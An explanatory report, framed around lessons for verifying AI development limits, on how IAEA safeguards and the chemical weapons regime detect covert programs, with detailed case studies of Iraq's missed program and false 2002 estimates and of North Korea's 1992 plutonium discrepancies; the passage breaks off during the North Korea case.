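# The track record of nonproliferation regimes in detecting covert weapons programs, and what it implies for limits on AI development

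## What do the treaties forbid, and how is cheating supposed to be found?

A nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspectors and export rules that governments use to try to keep a weapon from spreading to more states. The two most developed regimes cover nuclear and chemical weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, inspects nuclear material under it. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out its inspections. Under either treaty, a state gives up a weapon and opens part of its industry to foreign inspectors in exchange for some assurance that its neighbors have done the same.

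Several governments have cheated on the treaties, and most of what we know about finding covert weapons programs comes from their cases. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied nuclear inspection as a precedent for agreements to limit the training of AI systems, since those agreements would also need a way to catch violators.

### What members promise

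The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five members that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help another state make them, and they must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them.

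Two other articles matter a great deal for enforcement. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so a member may lawfully own a plant that could also make bomb material, as long as it reports the plant and uses it peacefully. Inspectors can check the report much more easily than the plant's purpose. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

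Inspections also cover some countries less fully than others. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspects only particular items there, as the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the agency inspects only selected facilities.

The CWC applies the same rules to every member. Each promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it owns. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, so whether a chemical is banned depends on its intended use. Chlorine, for example, may be used to treat water but not to fill shells.

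### Why fissile material is the hard part

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium, or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Getting this material is the hardest step in making a bomb, as Baker notes, while designing and assembling the weapon is relatively simple.

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, so the uranium route needs an enrichment plant to raise that share, usually with centrifuges. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) puts typical power-plant fuel at about 4 percent, and specialists class anything from 20 percent up as highly enriched. The plutonium route needs a reactor, where plutonium forms as uranium fuel absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates the plutonium from the used fuel.

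These are industrial undertakings, and the same plants serve civilian power programs. That is why the IAEA built its system around following the material.

### Safeguards, step by step

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting, measurement, surveillance and inspection of a state's nuclear material. They start with a declaration by the state. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for the agreements that NPT members sign. Under these agreements, a state counts its nuclear material, divides its facilities into zones where it can measure everything that enters and leaves, and reports the figures to the IAEA along with design information about each plant. Inspectors then visit to check the initial report.

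After that comes the bookkeeping, which Kuperman and colleagues compare to an audit. The operator takes the opening inventory of a zone, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a physical count:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + inputs − removals) − closing inventory

At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the measured inventory seldom matches the records exactly, because material sticks to equipment, scrap is hard to measure and instruments are imprecise. Kuperman and colleagues describe a large reprocessing plant that takes in 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, with a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent. The smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect there was 246 kg of plutonium, enough for about thirty bombs.

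The figure implies a plant handling about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 percent error is about 75 kg. To keep false alarms down to 5 percent, inspectors must disregard any gap smaller than about 1.6 times that error. For them to catch 95 percent of real losses, the loss must be about twice that threshold, or 3.3 times the error, which is roughly 250 kg.

The US National Academies were more optimistic in *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), concluding that safeguards like the IAEA's should detect any significant diversion from declared stocks. The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because the 246 kg is the limit of accounting alone, at a type of plant that very few countries own. Inspectors also put tamper-indicating seals on containers and cameras over storage ponds to learn whether anything moved between visits.

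In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Inspectors read the operator's records, take their own measurements and test the instruments. The 1972 template restricts them. On routine visits they may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. They normally give 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week elsewhere, although they may make some visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and have escorts accompany the others.

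If the IAEA judges that a state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include places the state has not declared. Under the template, the IAEA must consult the state and get its agreement. If the state refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, can declare the access essential and urgent and demand it, but inspectors cannot force their way in. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, found that the agency had rarely used this power because member states dislike the idea of inspectors entering a country without its permission.

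Staff in Vienna evaluate the results and draw a conclusion about each state every year. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes what happens when something is wrong. Inspectors report to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board decides whether to make a formal finding, and can then report the state to the UN Security Council. It can do this without proving that a bomb program exists, because the 1972 template requires only that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material.

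The governments on the IAEA's Board vote on whether to refer a country to the Security Council. On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran for the first time in 20 years, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). The vote was 23 in favor, three against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstaining (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and China hold vetoes on the Security Council, which is the only body in this process that can order sanctions binding on every state.

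### How much material, and how soon

To plan all this, the IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters. Its unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb components. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The timeliness goals, the agency's target times for detecting an abrupt diversion, come from the 2001 edition and apply to states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared activity.

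| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

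In the top rows, a state with metal in hand could have components in ten days, while the agency's goal allows a month to notice. But the conversion times apply only to a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out final assembly. A more practical problem, according to Roberts, is that the agency rarely met its timeliness goals and lacked the staff to do much better. Between 1987 and 2010, the material under safeguards, measured in significant quantities, grew fivefold while the number of inspection days stayed about level.

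All of these deadlines start when material leaves a declared stock, so they do not apply to material that a state never declared.

### Declared material and undeclared facilities

A government that wants a bomb can divert nuclear material it has declared to inspectors, or it can make the material at an undeclared facility, a site that it should have reported but did not. Accounting, seals and cameras guard against diversion, but they do very little to detect a plant that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors therefore distinguish between the correctness of a declaration (whether everything on the list is as described) and its completeness (whether anything is missing from the list).

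Until the 1990s the IAEA mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. The law did not confine it to that, since the 1972 template covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. But the same template limited routine visits to agreed points, and under it the agency was to request the minimum of information and avoid hampering industry. The agency came to read its mandate as if it covered only declared material, according to Roberts, and took the possibility of hidden sites seriously only after the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991.

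A group of US government consultants had warned of this weakness in 1946, saying that inspections would not be an adequate safeguard if countries ran their own nuclear industries (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*).

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. Some of its measures, such as environmental sampling, relied on powers the agency already had. Inspectors wipe surfaces in and around a building, and laboratories analyze the dust, sometimes particle by particle. Uranium particles keep the enrichment level they had when a plant produced them, so dust can contradict an operator's records years later. But inspectors have to reach the building, or at least its surroundings. A stray particle may also have arrived on second-hand equipment, so a positive sample often leads to a dispute with the state before it settles anything. The agency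 also began buying commercial satellite images, which require no state's permission and show new construction well, but not activity inside buildings.

Other measures needed new legal authority, and in 1997 the Board approved a model text for them, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and grants access to locations beyond its declared facilities. According to Baker, visits to suspect sites happen far more often under the protocol because asking for one no longer amounts to an accusation. Even so, most of the work was still checking declared sites. Roberts counted 1,750 inspections in 2010 and 142 visits under the protocol's wider access.

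The protocol is voluntary, and a government with something to hide has an obvious reason not to join. In mid-2025, it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements (IAEA, 2025). States that join must still be evaluated before the agency can reach its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 75 states had received that conclusion, and evaluations were continuing for another 63 that had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol.

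South Africa shows how hard it is to confirm that a declaration is complete, even when nobody obstructs the inspectors. The country built six bombs in the 1980s, dismantled them, joined the NPT and disclosed the whole program in 1993. It let inspectors visit any relevant place and interview former staff. The National Academies recount that the IAEA reconstructed the enrichment plant's daily output from its original records and found the total consistent with the declaration to within 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, about 5 percent of the stock. This was a good result, but the remaining uncertainty still amounted to roughly enough uranium for one bomb.

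For this reason, Kuperman and colleagues worry about a trade-off in the newer system. The IAEA may relax inspections at declared plants once it concludes that a state has no undeclared activity, which makes sense only if it can find undeclared plants.

### What national intelligence supplies

The main difficulty with a hidden site is knowing where to look. The IAEA has no spies, listening posts or satellites of its own. Some member governments have all three and pass on leads when they choose to.

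In the National Academies' assessment, satellites are good at spotting distinctive structures such as weapons bunkers but poor at identifying buildings that look like any other. Detecting radiation from afar is hardly an option, since instruments pick up nuclear material only from about 100 meters or less. Intercepted communications can expose suspicious activity, but a small store of material with few staff generates little to intercept. The surest source is a person who knows about the program. A well-known example is Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who spoke publicly about Israel's undeclared nuclear work. Even very repressive governments have had senior defectors, so a state running a secret program can never be certain that nobody has talked.

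Trade records provide another kind of evidence. NPT members may sell specialized nuclear equipment to non-nuclear states only if safeguards will cover the resulting material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments, keeps lists of sensitive goods, including some with ordinary industrial uses. Analysts can sometimes work out what a buyer is building from the license applications, refused sales and customs records that these export controls produce.

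Inspectors receive such a tip without most of its evidence, because the intelligence service protects its informant or intercept. The service also works for a government with its own policies. The IAEA can compare the claim with the state's declarations, satellite pictures and any dust samples it has, but it cannot question the informant. The best test is to visit the site, which is subject to all the limits on access described above. If the state refuses, the agency can neither confirm the allegation nor responsibly drop it. Relying on tips also gives an accused state an argument against the agency. In 2012, as Kuperman and colleagues relate, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization claimed that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the IAEA.

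Inspectors and intelligence agencies depend on each other. A spy agency can rarely enter a plant and measure what is there, and other governments will discount its reports if they distrust the government it serves. Its intelligence is most useful for showing inspectors where to look, since they are better able to establish what is there in a form that other states will accept.

### The chemical counterpart

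The CWC uses similar methods but can rely less on bookkeeping. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary commercial goods, and there is no chemical equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon. According to Mayhew and colleagues, members declare facilities associated with chemical weapons and accept routine inspections to confirm that nobody is making weapons there. Inspectors also investigate reports that someone has used chemical weapons.

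The CWC allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites outside the routine system. Any member may request one at short notice, anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The IAEA, by comparison, begins a special inspection by asking the suspected state to agree to it. The challenge inspection is much stronger on paper, but no CWC member has ever requested one.

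## Why was Iraq's bomb program missed before 1991 and imagined in 2003?

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted IAEA safeguards, then secretly worked toward a bomb for most of the 1980s. Inspectors learned of the program only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programs that Iraq had already given up. Investigators have since examined both episodes in detail, so Iraq's case can help explain how intelligence agencies underestimated a large program and then raised a false alarm about one that did not exist.

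### A secret program next to the declared one

The IAEA routinely visited the reactors and fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center. (Israel bombed one of the reactors, Osirak, in 1981.) Iraqi scientists worked on undeclared uranium enrichment in other buildings there and at other sites. According to the *Case Study* of Iraq in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, the effort formally began soon after war broke out with Iran in 1980. Iraq tried several enrichment methods at once. Its atomic energy commission favored electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. By 1990 Iraq had also built four trial centrifuges, two with foreign help.

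The inspectors were there only to check what Iraq had declared. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Introduction* to its book on verification names this limit as the system's main flaw. The agency also lacked people who would have recognized the work, and Kelley (2023) recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that it had no centrifuge experts on its staff. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, later became a deputy leader of the nuclear inspections in Iraq and writes as a participant.

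National intelligence services knew more, though accounts differ on how much. According to Kelley, Western services had followed the centrifuge program for years, and European newspapers often wrote about it. But the WMD Commission reported that in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, US agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. After the war they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb and had been pursuing a surprisingly wide range of enrichment technologies. Both accounts can be true if the agencies had noticed the centrifuge purchases, which left a trail through European companies, but not the size of the effort behind them.

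Some of what the intelligence agencies knew never reached the inspectors. For example, the al Qaim fertilizer plant, which US aircraft bombed on the third night of the air campaign in January 1991, was a major undeclared producer of refined uranium ore. Kelley writes that the US government knew what the plant was but the IAEA did not. The detection lag was about ten years for the inspectors and shorter for the intelligence agencies, though the agencies had firm knowledge of only part of the program.

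### What defeat made possible

A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, and that April the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and the Council made lifting economic sanctions conditional on this. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) ran the inspections, with an IAEA Action Team responsible for the nuclear ones.

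These inspectors had powers that inspectors under ordinary safeguards had never had. They could go anywhere at any time, see any document and question anyone. Iraq had no say over their nationality, their equipment or how long they stayed.

Iraq tried to hide the program anyway. Its first declaration was a few paragraphs long and described only activities the IAEA had known about before the war. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of military industry, had incriminating documents and equipment collected and hidden in various places. In early summer 1991, inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence of enrichment components. The officials then admitted to large enrichment programs but still understated the centrifuge work.

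The written proof of a weapons program came in September. Before dawn one day, a mostly American team of inspectors entered an office building that US intelligence had identified and began sorting through thousands of pages. Iraqi officials would not let the team keep what it took. The next day the inspectors raided a second building and refused to give anything back, which led to a standoff of several days in the parking lot. The papers they got out of the country included two progress reports that explicitly described the weapons program. According to Kelley, inspectors relied on those reports for years.

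The inspectors had a great deal of outside help. The United States and its allies briefed them in Bahrain before they entered Iraq, and US officials gave them drawings based on secret satellite photographs. Defectors described parts of the program. Centrifuge specialists from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands brought the serial numbers of machines they knew Iraq had bought, and searched for those machines. Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, not counting a large UN support staff.

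Many leads were wrong. Rumors of a nuclear site near a dam outside Mosul proved unfounded. French military divers searched the Tigris for the water intakes of an alleged underground reactor and found none. Some environmental samples seemed to show undeclared activity because they had contaminated one another at the IAEA, which led to false accusations against Iraq. Sampling rivers and canals was more useful, because it gave good evidence that Iraq was not secretly producing plutonium.

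The biological program took much longer to expose. Before the war, US agencies thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. In early 1995, after nearly four years of inspections, UNSCOM confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its civilian industry could use. After Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan that August, Iraq admitted that it had produced more than 30,000 liters of agent before the war and had armed bombs and missile warheads with it. Iraq had kept its production plant at al-Hakam through the most intrusive inspections yet tried, and UNSCOM supervised the plant's destruction only in 1996.

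After Kamel's defection, Iraqi officials blamed him for the earlier concealment and handed over a large store of documents. From then on Iraq cooperated better and declared most of its old centrifuge program. Kamel correctly told his debriefers that no weapons stockpiles remained. But the documents showed that Iraq had been deceiving inspectors since 1991, and many inspectors concluded that it still was.

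By this time the inspectors had a permanent presence in Iraq. The Action Team made about 1,500 visits and interviews between 1994 and 1998, mostly at factories that had no nuclear role but had machine tools that could have been used in a nuclear program. The inspections ended in December 1998. The WMD Commission blames Saddam Hussein, who had prevented the inspectors from doing their work. Kelley gives more weight to US bombing, which he thinks convinced Iraq that it was better off without inspectors. UNSCOM never worked inside the country again. The Action Team had to monitor Iraq from abroad for almost four years, mostly through news reports and commercial satellite images, and other governments gave it almost no information.

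### The October 2002 estimate

In December 2000, after the inspectors had left, US agencies still saw no major steps toward rebuilding Iraq's nuclear program. Their view began to change in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. In their joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and could have a bomb within the decade. They also judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, that it had resumed making chemical weapons, and that it probably had a stockpile of up to 500 tonnes. The WMD Commission found that all of these assessments were wrong.

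The nuclear judgment depended mainly on the tubes. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were poorly suited to that and more likely meant for a small artillery rocket, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The tubes had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Army analysts, whom the CIA regarded as the authorities on rockets, advised that the tubes were a poor choice for one, but they did not know the Iraqi rocket's specifications. In September 2002, the CIA rejected an officer's suggestion to obtain the plans of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

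Analysts read other facts about the tubes the same way. They took the price, up to $17.50 each, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them, though an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes with looser specifications. The order was large enough for at least 100,000 centrifuges, and the department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run close to that many. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and by then it is hard to imagine what evidence could have changed their minds.

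A second part of the nuclear case concerned uranium from Niger. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of it. The agencies could not confirm the story and left it out of the estimate's key judgments. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the supposed deal. State Department analysts soon had serious doubts about them, but the CIA did not examine them for months. In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. When the IAEA received copies of the documents, its staff immediately saw that they were forgeries. The signatures were fake, officials had the wrong titles, and one document gave Wednesday as the day of a meeting whose date fell on a Friday.

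The claim about mobile biological plants came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. He was an informant for German intelligence, which would not let the Americans question him. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, uses the case to show the risk of relying on another country's informant, whose honesty cannot easily be checked. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of Curveball's reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check his honesty, and its officers considered it the analysts' job to judge his credibility.

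There were warnings about Curveball, the Iraqi defector who said Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The Germans described him as "out of control" and at one point could not find him. Another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the path he said the mobile plants used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive the satellites. The CIA formally withdrew his reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

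The mistakes also reinforced one another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq had little chemical program left. They moved away from that view after Curveball's reports because they thought a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The figure of 500 tonnes came largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks and from estimates of what its factories could make. Analysts also thought activity at ammunition depots was growing in 2002. They did not realize that US satellites had begun photographing those depots much more often, which may account for much of the apparent increase.

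The public learned little of these doubts. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, found that the published version of the secret estimate left out the dissents from the Energy and State Departments and the Air Force, along with a box giving the agencies' confidence in each judgment.

### What inspectors and occupiers found

UN inspectors returned in November 2002. UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA again handled nuclear inspections. Iraq cooperated far more than it had in 1991. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Its inspectors also searched the records of Iraqi trading companies, and by March 2003 they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles, but it could not account for everything Iraq had once possessed, and it did not declare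 the country disarmed.

The inspectors did better than the intelligence agencies on the nuclear question partly because they could visit the sites and treated Iraq's explanations as claims to test. Their work did not prevent the invasion that month. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) describes how historians disagree about how much the weapons mattered to the decision. One school thinks the Bush administration acted mainly out of fear of Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists. The other thinks the main purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case a more accurate estimate might not have stopped the war.

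After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team with free access to the country and to captured officials, searched for the weapons for over a year. It concluded that Iraq's weapons capability had essentially been gone since 1991, although Saddam Hussein wanted to recreate it once sanctions ended. Iraq had stopped its nuclear work in 1991, and its ability to restart that work had declined steadily afterward. Two trailers that the CIA had identified as probable mobile biological plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

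Even this search left some uncertainty. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, told the Senate in October 2004 that he believed no hidden stocks remained but could not say so definitively, RFE/RL reported. He was right to be careful, because in 2014 Iraq disclosed some kilograms of uranium compounds at Mosul. The IAEA had apparently not known about them when it concluded, by 2012, that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material. Such a small amount posed little danger, but the case shows how hard it is to establish that a country has nothing left, even after an occupying army has searched it.

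### Did analysts over-correct?

The WMD Commission traces the false alarm partly to the earlier miss. After learning in 1991 how well Iraq could hide things, analysts began to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment, and in effect required proof that Iraq did not have weapons. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable informant could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. Lord Butler's British inquiry, the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), similarly found assessments "coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", as quoted by the Global Policy Forum.

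The timing does not fit this explanation very well. If the shock of 1991 had been the main cause, the nuclear estimates should have been too high throughout the 1990s. Instead, US agencies reported during that decade that Iraq wanted to rebuild its nuclear program but had not clearly begun. The Carnegie Endowment considers their assessments of the nuclear program before 2002 generally accurate, and those of the chemical and biological programs exaggerated. Butler's team also rated Britain's nuclear assessments higher than its chemical and biological ones, even though the nuclear program was the great surprise of 1991.

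So over-correction explains how analysts handled new evidence better than it explains when they changed their minds. The memory of 1991 made them ready to believe Iraq was cheating. The tubes and Curveball then gave them specific reasons to believe it, when no UN weapons inspectors were in Iraq to check.

Political pressure is another possible cause. The commission found no evidence that anyone had pressured analysts to change their judgments. The chapter *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* objects that the commission did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The chapter argues that the Clinton and Bush administrations were so committed to treating Iraq as a leading enemy that they never considered whether inspections had worked.

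Some of the commission's own evidence supports this. The Department of Energy rejected the claim about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, based on weak evidence such as attempted purchases of magnets and the Niger story. Its analyst later conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. That left the State Department's intelligence bureau as the only dissenter on whether Iraq was rebuilding the program. But the assessments of biological weapons began to harden in 2000, before Bush took office and before the attacks of September 2001, so his administration's plans for war cannot explain that change.

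### Why Iraq could not prove a negative

By the late 1990s Iraq was largely telling the truth when it denied having banned weapons, but hardly anyone believed it. Much of the difficulty began in the summer of 1991. Saddam Hussein had expected short-lived sanctions and inspections that he could evade. When the inspections proved more thorough, he ordered Kamel to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons before anyone found them. Only a handful of officials knew of the decision, and Iraq failed to document the destruction properly, so it lacked the best evidence that the weapons were gone. South Africa had an easier time because it could give inspectors the original production records of its enrichment plant.

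Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders then had no good option, because revealing more about past programs made other governments less likely to lift sanctions, but the sanctions also stayed if they kept denying everything. Subordinates made matters worse because they did not reliably act as ordered. Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with inspectors in August 1995, but officials still behaved as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a talk she gave.

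The Survey Group stressed a different motive, according to the WMD Commission. Saddam Hussein was afraid to reveal his weakness to Iran, so he tried to satisfy the UN while leaving his neighbors in doubt. Some of his own generals were surprised to learn in late 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. He may also have seen little need to persuade Washington, since he believed, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, that the CIA was much better at spying than it was.

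A deliberate bluff explains the ambiguity at the top, but Braut-Hegghammer's account better explains the confusion lower down, such as that over the aluminum tubes. The Survey Group heard that Iraqi engineers had asked for very exact tubes partly because they feared blame for inaccurate rockets and wanted to look as if they were fixing the problem. The CIA took the same exactness as evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges, so the engineers unknowingly helped make the case for war.

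Sincere attempts to comply could look just as bad. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander ordered another to remove references to "nerve agents". Powell presented it as proof of obstruction. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a later Pentagon study concluded Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the order, which was part of an effort to clear away remnants of the old programs.

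Full honesty also probably would not have ended the sanctions. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* cites Duelfer, a former UNSCOM official who later led the Survey Group, as saying that the Clinton administration did not want the UN to find Iraq in compliance. From the mid-1990s, US policy was to replace the government in Baghdad. If Saddam expected the sanctions to continue whatever he disclosed, he had much less reason to disclose anything.

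### How much depended on defeat, sanctions and the threat of attack?

The inspections of the 1990s were a success, judged by their results. By the end of 1992 the Action Team had dealt with most of the nuclear facilities and accounted for Iraq's highly enriched uranium. Iraq never restarted the program. It is less clear whether inspectors could have achieved this without a war.

Iraq accepted searches of any site because it had lost the Gulf War, and inspectors almost certainly could not have gained that access otherwise. Ordinary safeguards throughout the 1980s had revealed nothing. Coalition aircraft bombed nearly all of the key nuclear facilities during the war, but the coalition did not know about every site, and inspectors were still demolishing major nuclear buildings in the spring of 1992.

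Sanctions gave Saddam Hussein a reason to disarm and made rebuilding difficult. The Survey Group found that ending them had become his first priority by the mid-1990s. As the economy declined, many of his nuclear scientists left for better jobs abroad. The UN also paid for the inspections with revenue from the oil it allowed Iraq to sell under the sanctions. The sanctions weakened over time, however. Oil revenue rose in the late 1990s, and Saddam Hussein used some of the money to raise the salaries of scientists at the atomic energy commission.

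The years from 1998 to 2002 offer a rough test of what held Iraq back, since sanctions remained but the UN weapons inspectors were gone. Iraq did not revive its nuclear program in that time, and former officials told the Survey Group that it could not have done so in 2002 even if Saddam Hussein had ordered it. This is evidence that sanctions can contain a program after inspectors have dismantled it, but much weaker evidence that they could have stopped the intact program of 1990. Sanctions also did not change what Saddam wanted, so outside governments might have had to keep up the pressure for as long as he was in power.

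The threat of attack mattered most at the end. US analysts believed that Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 partly to avoid an American attack, and Kelley describes its cooperation in 2003 as a futile attempt to delay one. Force mattered less in 1995, when import records exposed the biological program and Kamel then defected. But UNSCOM could confront Iraqi officials with those records only because Iraq had lost the war four years earlier.

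## How was North Korea caught in 1992, and why did it still get the bomb?

Inspectors missed Iraq's weapons program for a decade, but in North Korea, IAEA inspectors working under ordinary safeguards found signs of cheating within three months of the country's first declaration. Less than a year after that declaration, the agency's Board formally found North Korea in breach of its obligations. But nobody could make North Korea open the sites the inspectors wanted to see, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

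### What the samples showed

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. By then it had a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear center, and a nearly finished reprocessing plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. According to *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of IAEA inspections in four countries, the reactor ran on natural uranium, so North Korea could make plutonium without enriching uranium.

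North Korea declared on 4 May 1992 that it had separated plutonium at the plant only once, in 1990, and had obtained a small quantity from damaged fuel rods. When Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, visited later that month, officials told him that their only earlier experience was an experiment in the mid-1970s that had yielded a few grams. They said they had then built the Radiochemical Laboratory without first building a pilot plant.

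Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste left over from separating it. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and the waste keeps traces of the same fuel. If the declaration was accurate, the plutonium, the waste and the reactor's operating history should have agreed. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), contradictions between them began to appear in July 1992.

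Blix described these contradictions to the UN Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA, 1993). He said the waste and the plutonium were "like two gloves which don't match", which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. The analyses suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, not once. They could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, which could be the difference between a laboratory experiment and a large part of a bomb.

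In a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated at an NPT conference, North Korea claimed that it had put solution from its early plutonium experiment into the waste tank and had told Blix so during his visit. This innocent explanation might account for odd traces in the waste, but it does not explain why the plutonium itself did not match the fuel it had supposedly come from.

New samples of waste could have settled the matter, and waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic meters of waste. In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials briefly visit two places at Yongbyon. One had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the other appeared to be a one-story building containing military equipment.

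The agency then received satellite pictures from a third party it did not name. Pictures taken during the building's construction showed a lower floor, since hidden by landscaping, with a layout that strongly suggested waste disposal. Others, taken that autumn, showed a second site being covered with earth. The road to it was gone, and there were newly planted trees and shrubs. The second site's layout closely resembled that of a waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which inspectors knew well by then.

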